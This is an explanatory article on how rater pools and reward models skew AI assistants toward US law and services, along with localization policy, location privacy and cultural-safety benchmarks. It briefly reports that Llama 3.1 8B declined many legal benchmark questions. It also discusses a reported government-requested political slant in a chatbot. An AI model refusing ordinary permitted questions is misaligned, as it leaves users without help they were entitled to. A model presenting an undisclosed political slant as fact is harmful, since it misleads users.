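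*AllotNet* (2026), a study of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, cites earlier work finding that when raters' preferences depend on information missing from a reward model's data, the model learns the equivalent of a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of Americans, Britons and Australians. Each rater likes their own country's crisis line best and an international directory second, and has no preference between the two foreign lines. The directory wins 67% of its comparisons and each national line wins 44%, so the reward model scores the directory highest even though no rater ranked it first.

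The directory is a reasonable compromise for a user who could be anywhere. Such compromises are rarer in tax and employment law, where an answer that raters everywhere find tolerable may not match any country's rules.

### Recruiting raters in more countries

New ratings avoid most of the lost precision. The table shows what 1,000 comparisons are worth if 5% of users are American:

| Comparisons by Americans | Comparisons by others | Weights | Effective sample size |
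|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 0.056 and 9.5 | 111 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.1 and 1.9 | 552 |
| 50 | 950 | 1 and 1 | 1,000 |

A pool that matches the users gives the most precise average over all of them, but it leaves only 50 comparisons for learning what Americans prefer. An even split loses almost half of that precision but provides equal information about both groups. The right quotas therefore depend on whether the developer wants one answer for everybody or answers that vary by country. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats choosing what to estimate as the central challenge, ahead of fitting a more elaborate model.

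Saakyan and colleagues recommend setting quotas for cultural quadrants as well as for age, gender and ethnicity. For questions about law and services, quotas should be set by country, because a recruiter could otherwise fill a quadrant with raters from a single country.

Screening can undo the effect of recruiting raters from many countries. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly because they agreed with its researchers, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses InstructGPT as an example of raters extending the designers' own judgment. A developer who hires in 20 countries and then applies a similar test may get uniform ratings despite the diverse pool. Comparing the countries' ratings before and after screening would show whether this had happened.

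### Offering raters answers that differ

Raters also can't choose an answer they aren't shown. If both answers give 988, the US crisis line, a British rater can't choose one that gives 116 123, the Samaritans' number in the UK, and hiring more British raters won't help.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday chatbot questions. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express different values. They then had 21 language models answer the same questions. By their measure, the models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people, and nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values.

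Developers usually get the answers for a comparison by sampling a model several times. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. When they instead asked the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the average rose to 60%.

The change made a large difference to training. The researchers took questions from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as tradition. Models tuned on ordinary samples beat the original model at expressing that value only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Models tuned on the deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. Varied answers from one model also worked better than ordinary samples from 21 models. GPT-4o both labeled the data and judged the results, so the experiment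 shows what a model can learn from consistent choices, and real raters are less consistent than that.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each comparison took three minutes, which is a guess, pay alone would have totaled between about $330,000 and $1 million.

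The dataset covers differences in values but not in jurisdiction, and asking for diverse values wouldn't necessarily produce answers with different hotlines or tax rules. A developer can adapt the technique by having a model write a separate answer for each of several countries, with the correct hotline number or law.

### Using AI in place of missing raters

A cheaper option is to have a model predict what raters in other countries would say. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four models on 7,119 items from DICES-990, CREHate and D3. They fine-tuned two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on human ratings, and prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to answer as raters from each cultural quadrant.

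They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that were really unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flagged. They compared the models with a baseline that calls everything unsafe. The models beat this baseline on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants. In two of D3's quadrants, every model did about as well as the baseline or worse.

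All four models were small or built for speed, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. A developer who wants to try one should first test it on countries for which human ratings exist. But a model that closely matches American and Indian raters could still misrepresent the views of Kenyans.

Models may be more useful for deciding which items need more human raters. Saakyan and colleagues took 485 culturally sensitive comments from D3, defined as those only one quadrant would judge unsafe, and 485 that every quadrant judged safe. They trained the two small models to tell the two groups apart. Gemma scored 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71, though only Gemma's result was significantly better than the baseline. The improvement was modest, since flagging every comment in this evenly split set would score 0.67.

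Even a weak filter could save money. Suppose one item in nine is sensitive, the rest are safe, and the model classifies 72% of each group correctly. It would flag about a third of all items. Three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms, but the developer would pay extra raters only for the flagged items. The filter would miss some sensitive items, so the developer should also send those raters a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many. Saakyan and colleagues also point out that training the filter requires human ratings of similar material, which a developer starting on a new subject won't have.

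### Keeping the disagreement

Many developers reduce several people's ratings to a majority vote before training. In the original crisis line pool, this would record 988 as the winner and discard the 29% of choices that went to the other answer. Keeping every rating preserves that information, and in Ali and colleagues' experiment it reduced toxicity more than changing whose ratings they used. But a single reward model still averages the groups' preferences.

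In the experiments in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), which used sequences of actions rather than chatbot answers, most users favored one target and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model learned the preference for safe behavior that all users shared, but it also gave too much reward for pursuing the majority's target. A single reward model may therefore be enough to teach an assistant never to encourage suicide, which raters everywhere want, but the assistant may still recommend the crisis line of the country most raters come from.

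The alternative is to fit a reward for each group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes methods that sort raters by demographics or by their apparent preferences and train a separate reward model for each cluster. Some then tune the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst, which protects minorities from being outvoted. For a jurisdictional default, the natural version is a single reward model that takes the user's country as an extra input. The crisis line example shows the difference, with β at 0.5 and no initial preference between the answers:

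| Reward model | How often a US user gets 988 | How often a user elsewhere gets 988 |
|---|---|---|
| One for everybody, original pool | 86% | 86% |
| One for everybody, reweighted | 26% | 26% |
| Country as an input | 90% | 22% |

Only the last row gives Americans and non-Americans different answers. Even there, 22% of users elsewhere get a wrong answer, because 35% of the invented non-American raters preferred 988. Most of those raters presumably didn't know that 988 doesn't work where they live. Raters can reasonably vote on how blunt an answer should be, but phone numbers should come from a verified list.

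The extra input has to be the country the answer is for. If a rater in Leeds judged a question from Chicago and the developer entered the rater's country, the model would learn to refer people in Illinois to Samaritans, a British crisis line.

There is little evidence that separate rewards work better, and researchers don't appear to have compared a location-conditioned reward model with majority voting on the same safety ratings. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled reward model trained on 1,113 PRISM participants correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others, compared with 50% for guessing. A matched model with about a fourteenth as many parameters did only about three points worse. Some of the remaining errors must be noise, since people contradict themselves, but the small gain from size suggests that a bigger pooled model wouldn't remove most of them. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, tuning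 on one country's PRISM ratings added between 0.3 and 3.6 points on average.

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the largest gain, in *DiverValue-Bench*. They had GPT-4o write pairs of answers to fit or violate the stated preferences of 1,396 PRISM participants, whose profiles included country of birth. Tuning on these pairs raised the share of answers that matched the user's preferences from about 27% to between 78% and 89%. The seven preferences were for qualities such as creativity, fluency and factuality, and none concerned a country. The experiment shows that a model can learn to follow a profile, but not that the country in the profile made a difference.

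Splitting the data by country leaves little for each one. The PRISM training set in *PEBS* has 21,474 comparisons from people in 75 countries, an average of 286 per country, and the smaller countries have far fewer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this problem is worse for methods for individual users. These methods get around it by describing each user with a few numbers, such as weights on components that all users share.

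A developer can use partial pooling to estimate each country's preferences, starting at the overall average and moving towards the country's own ratings as they accumulate. In a simple version, a country's own data get the weight n / (n + k), where n is its number of comparisons and k is larger when ratings are noisier relative to the real differences between countries. If k is 50, a country with 10 comparisons gets 17% of its estimate from its own raters, and one with 450 gets 90%. Countries with few comparisons therefore stay close to the overall average, which is the default the developer was trying to remove.

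Equal amounts of data don't guarantee equal results either. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports that tuning models to match different groups' opinions, using the same amount of data for each, helped some groups more than others. The tuning also changed how readily the models told users what they wanted to hear. These changes differed by group, and some measures of the tendency rose while others fell, so the changes canceled out in a single average score. Developers should therefore report each measure separately for each country, including measures of abilities they weren't trying to change.

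### Writing examples about local law and custom

Instead of searching for the right raters, a developer can write preference pairs in which the better answer is correct for a named place. Yin, Qiu and colleagues did this for 50 countries in *SAFEWORLD* (2024). They asked GPT-4-turbo for 100 customs and laws from each country, checked them with other AI tools, and had raters from a crowd-work site confirm them. After a further round for regions and ethnic groups, they had 7,447 customs and 6,652 laws and policies.

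GPT-4-turbo then wrote four kinds of questions, each calling for a different kind of answer. The first kind describes something that breaks local rules, such as flying a drone in a Tokyo park, and the assistant should point this out. The second describes a plan without naming a country, such as painting a mural facing a historic landmark, and the assistant should mention places where this would need permission. The third asks the assistant to impose one group's rules on another, which it should decline to do. The fourth is harmless, such as an 18-year-old in Alberta asking about legal cannabis, and the assistant should answer without a warning.

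The researchers trained Zephyr, a small open model, on 45,746 pairs using DPO. In 26,382 of the pairs, the worse answer cited the right rule but gave the wrong kind of answer. In the other 19,364, it gave the right kind but cited a false rule. The test questions used rules that did not appear in training:

| Model | Expected rules it mentioned | Cited rules that were the expected ones | Cited rules confirmed online | Right kind of answer |
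|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before this training | 17% | 9% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 38% | 16% | 63% | 28% |
| GPT-4-turbo, given the correct rules | 37% | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Zephyr after this training | 50% | 22% | 64% | 73% |

People from nine countries also compared 160 of the trained model's answers with GPT-4o's. The trained model's win rate was 18 to 20 points higher than GPT-4o's for helpfulness and harmlessness, and nearly half the comparisons were ties.

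The trained model improved mostly in choosing the right kind of answer. Yin and colleagues designed the four kinds and trained the model on them, while GPT-4-turbo had to guess what the test required, so the comparison favors the trained model. Both kinds of pair were useful. Without the pairs that contained false rules, the share of cited rules that could be verified online fell to 47%, about where Zephyr had started.

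The weak point is that GPT-4-turbo, an American company's model, supplied the rules, so the dataset contains that model's version of other countries' laws. Local raters can reject a false rule, but they are crowd workers, not lawyers, and won't necessarily notice a missing one. India has no national ban on cow slaughter, and its states make their own laws on the subject, but even Yin and colleagues write that national law prohibits it, with exceptions in some states. An assistant trained on an error like that would state it as fact. It would also go on citing a correct law after the law changed.

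*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) relied on native speakers instead. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters gathered questions about their own cultures and scored nine models' answers from 1 to 10. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each of the 3,490 questions and tuned four small models on the pairs. The largest gain was on Chinese questions, where Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose 29%, from 3.78 to 4.88. In most comparisons, tuning on these pairs also worked better than tuning on larger general-purpose preference datasets.

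Models that knew little about a culture gained little. Mistral 7B's score on Japanese questions went from 2.34 to 2.35. The researchers also tested a version of Llama that had received extra training on Japanese text, and the difference was striking:

| Score on Japanese questions | Before tuning on native preferences | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 |
| The same model with extra training on Japanese text | 5.69 | 6.01 |

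The extra Japanese text added about three points, and the native raters' preferences added less than half a point. Preference data can train a model to choose among answers it can already produce, but it is a poor way to add new information. If an assistant lacks information about Kenyan employment law, its developer needs to train it on Kenyan legal texts before collecting preferences from Kenyan raters.

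Guo and colleagues also varied whether the training questions were about the raters' own culture or foreign ones. Scores on the home culture were lowest with foreign questions alone and highest with a mixture. The raters were native speakers in every case, so this result concerns the subject of the questions, not the raters' nationality.

A more recent experiment raises doubts about how much local knowledge such training imparts. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AdaCultureSafe*, tested models on the customs of 22 countries, with multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge and hostile questions to measure respect. One hostile question invited the model to condemn ancestor worship in Vietnam. Knowing a custom had almost no correlation with answering respectfully about it. The researchers then tuned Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on examples about Chinese culture alone:

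| Customs of | Change in respect score | Change in knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| China | +12.6 | −0.3 |
| Japan | +14.7 | 0.0 |
| United States | +10.2 | +0.3 |
| All 22 countries | +12.0 | +0.2 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to draw on its cultural knowledge. But the gain was no larger for China than for many other countries, so the model may have learned something simpler, such as not to disparage anyone's customs. That is useful, but it won't stop an assistant from giving the wrong hotline. If respect scores rise while knowledge scores stay flat, developers should assume that the assistant has become more polite about foreign law but not more accurate.

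The final test should use questions written by someone other than the developer. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) is one candidate because it spans countries with a wide range of legal frameworks, religious norms and taboos. It also covers models built for particular countries, so a developer can compare a corrected global assistant with a local one.

### Stereotypes and minorities within countries

Critics can object that this treats nationality as a proxy for opinions. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the cultural map they use may reflect essentialism, the belief that members of a culture share a fixed nature, and may stigmatize developing countries. They also warn of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring one person's views from a group's average.

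The survey by Zhang and colleagues supports the objection. In all five countries, substantial numbers of people preferred answers from each of the four quadrants, so knowing that someone is Brazilian does little to help predict which answer they want. In D3, disagreement was also larger within countries than between cultural zones.

Quotas can also hide minority views. A random sample of 50 Indians would include three or four people from West Bengal, where cow slaughter is legal, and a majority vote would override their answers. Preference pairs can have the same effect. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* uses pairs that mark a group's most popular opinion as right and every other opinion as wrong, even if a large minority held it. CARE uses two Arab raters to represent more than 20 countries with different laws.

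A nationality quota determines whom a developer asks, without assuming what they will say. Without a quota, the supplier's hiring decides the mix of nationalities. If people within a country disagree widely, the developer has reason to recruit more raters there, set quotas for regions and minorities, and keep the individual ratings.

That reply doesn't cover reward models that take a country as an input, because they apply a group's average to each user. This is appropriate for law and services, since Britain's pepper spray ban and emergency numbers apply to everyone there. Doing the same for tone, religion or tolerance of risk is stereotyping, and a secular user in a religious country would get answers meant for religious users. A developer can avoid much of the problem by using location only for matters that location determines and letting users say how they want to be spoken to.

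Medical thresholds fall between the two. How soon a person with a headache should see a doctor depends partly on the local health system, including the wait for an appointment and the cost of an emergency visit, and partly on the patient's attitude to risk. Ratings from people in that country reflect both. To separate them, the developer would have to ask raters for their reasons, as Zhang and colleagues did for 44% of their comparisons.

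## Handling location when the assistant answers

Corrected training data can make an assistant less likely to assume that a user is in the United States, but the assistant can't learn from that data that a particular user is in Leeds. The developer also needs rules for using a location the assistant knows and for answering when it doesn't know one.

### When to ask and when to answer at once

A simple procedure could run as follows:

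1. If the answer is the same everywhere, give it.
2. If the user has named a place, answer for that place. What matters is where the problem is, so a mother in London asking about her son in Boston needs an American number.
3. If the assistant doesn't know the place and someone could come to harm within minutes, give help that works in as many countries as possible and ask for the location in the same message.
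4. If there is time, ask for the location when the details matter, compare a few countries when the comparison is short, and keep to general principles when the user only wants to understand the subject.
5. If the answer still assumes a country, name it in the first sentence.

Asking first makes sense when

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that the assistant's best guess at the country is right, L is the harm from answering for the wrong country, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose that for a tax question p is 0.6, L is 10 and c is 1, in arbitrary units. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10, or 4, so asking is better. If someone is in immediate danger, L might be 100, but c might be 50 because the person could give up before replying. Guessing then costs 40 and asking costs 50. The assistant can avoid much of both costs by listing numbers for several countries and asking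 for the location in the same message.

| The user writes | If the assistant doesn't know the country |
|---|---|
| When is my tax return due? | Compare: usually April 15 in the US, January 31 for online returns in the UK, and October 31 for Australians who file their own |
| How much tax will I pay on a bonus? | Ask, because the calculation differs in every country |
| Can I challenge my dismissal? | Ask, and warn immediately that deadlines can be short |
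| What is insider trading? | Keep to general principles |
| My father has collapsed. | Say to call emergency services, list the main numbers by country and give first-aid steps without waiting for a reply |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, includes sample replies that use several of these options. When a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number, the assistant gives the number for Toronto. When a user types "legal insider trading", the assistant refers to the rules of "the country's securities regulator" without naming a country. The assistant advises a user with a gas leak to contact local emergency services, which is correct in any country but only helps users who know the number.

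### Looking up crisis lines

A phone number that a language model gives from memory may be out of date. For example, a model trained before November 2023 could not have learned that 988 works as a crisis line in Canada. A maintained directory avoids this problem because its staff can correct an entry the day a number changes, and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

ChatGPT now gets information about crisis lines through a partnership with a company called ThroughLine, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. When OpenAI's systems detect possible distress, ChatGPT may show a short message such as "Help is available". It offers helplines chosen for the user's location, and the user can contact them with one click. Helpline staff can't see the user's ChatGPT conversation.

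The Model Spec's sample reply to a suicidal user is less helpful to people outside the United States. It identifies 988 as the number for the United States but only tells people elsewhere to check with local health services. ChatGPT can make up for this with the ThroughLine helplines. OpenAI describes those as a feature of its own products, so a company that builds a counseling app on OpenAI's models should connect a helpline directory itself.

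If the app can't find the user's location or the directory has no entry for it, the app should show an international directory instead of falling back on American numbers, as Earkick's web app did. Each entry should also record the helpline's languages, the date someone last checked it, and its opening hours, since a correct number is little use to someone who calls when the line is closed.

### When the assistant knows the city but not the law

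Telling a model the user's location doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Place Matters* with 100 Reddit posts about legal problems in housing, employment, family law, and crime or traffic. They removed signs of each post's origin and rewrote it in three versions, which told the models that the problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney.

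The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models behind popular chatbots in late 2024. For each problem, a model had to answer the question, cite a supporting law and summarize that law. The researchers ran each request ten times and kept the most common response, which left 900 to check. Two lawyers on the team looked up the laws and marked any hallucinations, meaning claims that didn't match the law. A minor hallucination could be a citation to the wrong subsection, while a major one got the law substantially wrong.

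| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with any hallucination | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Responses with a major hallucination | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Major hallucinations among responses that cited a law | 26% | 42% | 51% |
| Different laws cited | 37 | 78 | 62 |

The third row leaves out the 86 responses labeled as having no applicable law, which the researchers counted in their totals. When a model did cite a law for Sydney, its summary was seriously wrong about half the time. GPT-4o made 13 major errors in 100 responses for Los Angeles, compared with 40 for London and 38 for Sydney.

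Curran and colleagues suggest that answers about larger jurisdictions may contain fewer hallucinations because more people write about those jurisdictions' laws online. Their Sydney results fit this explanation. Hallucinations appeared in 39% of responses citing the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, and in all 32 responses citing the Residential Tenancies Act, which covers only New South Wales. Across all employment questions, the hallucination rate was 41% for Sydney and 43% for Los Angeles.

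Population can't be the whole explanation, though, because England and Wales have more people than California, and models still did worse on the London questions than on the Los Angeles ones. How the law is organized may also matter, since models could answer many of the Los Angeles family questions from a single California code, while the London answers came from several acts. The Reddit forum is also mostly American, so its problems may suit American law better even without the American terms.

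The study measured whether models described their sources correctly, not whether their advice was right. In one Los Angeles example, a model gave the correct 21-day deadline for a landlord to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection. The models are also two years old. The percentages therefore don't show how often current chatbots give bad legal advice, but they do show that developers can't assume an assistant tested in one place will be as accurate elsewhere.

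Repeating a question can help identify unreliable answers. The more often a model gave the same response in ten tries, the less often that response contained a hallucination. The rank correlation across the ten levels of agreement was −0.89, but only −0.60 for GPT-4o. A developer could run a legal question several times and have the assistant consult the current statute when the answers differ. Consulting the statute every time would be safer, since a model can repeat the same mistake ten times.

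### Facts and disputed norms

An assistant should match details such as emergency numbers, filing deadlines, court procedures and drug names to the user's country. Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen, and someone who doesn't know they are the same drug could take both and exceed the safe dose.

People disagree about whether an assistant should follow local law on speech, religion and sexuality. Developers can resolve part of this disagreement by distinguishing between describing a law and enforcing it. A gay couple planning a trip need to know if the country they are visiting could imprison them, and an assistant that leaves this out puts them in danger. Telling them about the law doesn't require the assistant to refuse to discuss gay rights with people who live there.

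### OpenAI's localization policy

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) describes the company's approach to adapting ChatGPT for individual countries, including a pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Localization may change ChatGPT's language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything the law requires it to add.

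The Model Spec contains the detailed rules. Its red lines apply to every use of OpenAI's models and prohibit helping with persecution, mass surveillance or the erosion of participation in civic life. For ChatGPT and other consumer products, a further principle prevents localization from overriding the document's binding rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February post states the same principle without the exception, although OpenAI's promise there to label legally required omissions implies that the exception applies.

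These quotations come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes on subjects such as teenagers and false premises, along with minor edits, but no change to localization. OpenAI also acknowledges in the Model Spec that its released models don't yet fully follow it.

On the day OpenAI announced its policy, the news site Semafor published *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), about a much more contentious project. OpenAI was reportedly working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a "political line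 consistent with the monarchy's". G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and an investment firm backed by G42 owns shares in OpenAI.

One side in the negotiation hoped that the global version of ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with a notice whenever Emirati law restricted an answer. The details were still unsettled when Albergotti wrote. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a user asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, and ChatGPT replies that the request violates the law there.

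A chatbot that favored the monarchy's politics would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts, but that promise covers products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and this version is for a government. The Model Spec's duty to label changes applies to changes the law requires. A political slant that the government wanted but no law required might therefore fall outside both rules, although the red line against manipulation would still apply.

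The rules also protect more strongly against hostile content than against withheld information. The Model Spec prohibits hateful content about sexual orientation at its highest level of authority, so OpenAI's own instructions for a local version can't override the ban. But it allows the assistant to withhold information about homosexuality where the law requires this, provided the assistant tells the user.

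### Deference to local law or a common floor of rights

One argument for following local law is that it keeps the assistant available. If ChatGPT ignored a country's speech laws, the government could block it, and residents would lose its help with health, schoolwork and taxes as well as politics. OpenAI gives universal access as its reason for operating within legal limits. A critic can reply that governments could then use the threat of a ban to obtain concessions, and that other governments would learn from each concession what they can ask for. Albergotti notes that Facebook, Google and Apple have long had to censor content to operate in some countries.

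Another argument is that national laws have an authority that companies and their raters lack. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeLawBench* that laws are also a clearer standard of safety than researchers' own categories, and that they reflect moral principles rooted in a society. These arguments work well for traffic rules and food standards, but less well for laws made without the consent of the people they restrict. Some laws also order the persecution of minorities. Nor does a law show that a country's people agree, since Zhang and colleagues found a wide range of values in all five countries they surveyed.

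Supporters of a minimum set of rights for all users hold that some protections shouldn't depend on where a user lives. For example, a gay teenager in a country that bans discussion of homosexuality may have few other safe places to ask about it. Deciding who sets that minimum is difficult. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while American law generally protects it as speech. A company in San Francisco that applied the American position everywhere would still be imposing one country's default.

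A minimum standard based on international human rights agreements would be less parochial, but these agreements allow some limits on speech, and governments interpret them differently. A standard that many countries could accept would probably have to be narrow. It could require assistants to provide safety-critical information, refuse to help with persecution and avoid undisclosed political slant. People who consider access to information about sexuality a basic right will find that inadequate.

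Much of the disagreement is about whether people are better off with a restricted assistant than with none, which depends partly on their alternatives. Albergotti points out that people can run open models on their own devices, where most restrictions don't apply. But this takes some skill and a suitable device, which a teenager may not have.

An undisclosed political slant is harder to defend than a labeled omission. Users who are told that part of an answer was removed for legal reasons know to look elsewhere, but they get no such warning when a government's position is presented as neutral fact. A label still doesn't supply the missing information, and looking for it elsewhere may be dangerous.

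Hiring local raters wouldn't settle the dispute. In a country that punishes certain speech, raters may mark it down because they disapprove of it, fear the consequences of approving it, or are applying the law. Their ratings look the same in all three cases, so a developer who trains on them could end up treating censorship as a local preference.

### Wrong locations and privacy

An assistant can get a location from the user's words, account settings, device or IP address. It can also guess from the user's language, which is much less reliable because people speak Spanish, Arabic and English in many countries. An IP address can mislead too, as when Hart's VPN changed the crisis phone numbers that ChatGPT and Gemini gave.

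Even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose a product identifies the right country for 98% of 50,000 people in crisis. The other 1,000 would get the wrong helpline. Labeling the number with its country, such as "Samaritans, UK and Ireland: 116 123", helps users notice the mistake. The product should also include a link for people who are somewhere else, and should always use the location a user states over one it inferred.

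Some users will lie about where they live. A person could claim to be in Alberta, where cannabis is legal, to get advice about growing it. A developer can accept this risk for minor matters, but for serious ones the rule shouldn't depend on location. The Model Spec, for instance, bars detailed recipes for methamphetamine whatever the context. It also tells the assistant not to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intentions. Asking where they live for that purpose would have a similar flaw, because users would soon learn which country to name.

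Location data can put users at risk. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a record linking a person's location to a question about being gay could help convict them. Developers can reduce the risk by using the least precise location that the answer requires. The country is enough for suggesting a national helpline, but questions about tenancy law may require the state or province, and questions about parking rules require the city. The product can work out the country from the IP address, which its servers receive anyway, pass only a country code to the model, and then delete the code. Anything more precise should require the user's permission.

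Detecting distress raises a separate privacy concern. In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the pages a person views can trigger the message offering help, as can what they type. The message may therefore reach someone who would never tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, but software has to examine what they read for signs of crisis.

### Acceptance tests

After a correction, the developer should repeat the audit that leaves out the user's location, using new prompts as well as the originals. A lower share of answers that assume the user is in the United States isn't enough to pass, because the assistant may now assume Britain instead or ask for a location before answering anything. The developer should also count answers that assume other countries and unnecessary questions from the assistant.

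In the next test, the developer asks the same question several times, naming a different country as the user's location each time, and checks that the answer changes where the rules differ and stays the same where they don't. Questions about crisis lines need many trials because failures should be rare. If an assistant gives the right phone number in all 300 independent trials for one country, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Thirty perfect trials would rule out only rates above about 10%.

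Developers can use published benchmarks to add questions they didn't write, but the available ones measure different things. *Schützen* (2026) has 3,978 prompts in Bulgarian and the same number in German. In each language, 315 prompts concern sensitive national topics, including legal and human rights matters. The researchers tested 15 models, 12 in each language, and nearly all gave safe answers more than 95% of the time. Claude 3.7 reached 99.92% in both languages.

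Those scores probably overstate how safe the models were, because the automatic judge that produced them missed most of the answers that people considered unsafe. On a sample that people had also labeled, the judge's reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that it caught only about 7% of the unsafe Bulgarian answers and 18% of the unsafe German ones. They also imply that people considered roughly a tenth of the answers unsafe.

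The figures in *Schützen* don't support its conclusion that most models did noticeably worse on the national topics. For each model with detailed results, the automatic judge marked at most 1% of the answers on those topics unsafe (no more than three of 315), and most of these models did worse on general requests for help with wrongdoing. A developer could still use the 315 prompts, but with Bulgarian and German reviewers instead of the automatic judge. The reviewers would also have to check whether the answers apply the right country's law, since a refusal counts as safe whichever country's law it was based on.

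SafeLawBench tests legal knowledge more directly, with 24,860 multiple-choice questions and 1,106 open questions based mainly on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong. The 20 models Cao and colleagues tested averaged 68.8% on the multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 80.5%, and GPT-4o scored 80.3%. Newer models may well do better.

AI models converted much of the legal material into questions, and only 89.8% of the questions the researchers sampled were correct. Even a model that knew the law perfectly might score only slightly above 90%. The headline scores also combine two legal systems, which a developer should separate because an answer that is right in Shenzhen can be wrong across the border in Hong Kong. The researchers also found that Llama 3.1 8B declined many questions, so its score of 65.3% reflects refusals as well as knowledge.

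The cultural part of *XL-SafetyBench* tests whether an assistant notices a local problem that the user hasn't mentioned. It has 100 scenarios for each of ten countries, written in the country's main language. In each one, the user asks for help with an ordinary task that includes a cultural or legal mistake, such as giving chrysanthemums, which signify death in France, as a thank-you present. A quarter of the scenarios concern legal dangers, such as photography restrictions or blasphemy laws. The score is the share of relevant answers that point out the problem:

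| | US | South Korea | Germany | Türkiye | India | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 89.0% | 70.7% | 64.0% | 63.0% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.0% | 88.0% | 71.0% | 54.0% | 58.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% | 63.0% | 64.4% |
| Average of ten models | 69.5% | 59.8% | 51.6% | 38.5% | 37.7% | 49.9% |

The models often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. On average, they recognized the problem 83.2% of the time when the researchers put it in a short, direct question, but only 49.9% of the time when it was part of a longer task. A developer who only asks direct questions about local law will therefore overestimate how often the assistant warns users who don't know there is a problem. Building a model for a particular country didn't guarantee success either, since most of the 27 such models scored below 15%.

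The benchmark tests each country in only one language, so India's low score could reflect the models' weaker Hindi as well as less knowledge of India. The 25 legal scenarios for each country cover just five issues, with five versions of each. Five issues are enough to reveal a serious weakness but too few to certify that an assistant knows a country's law.
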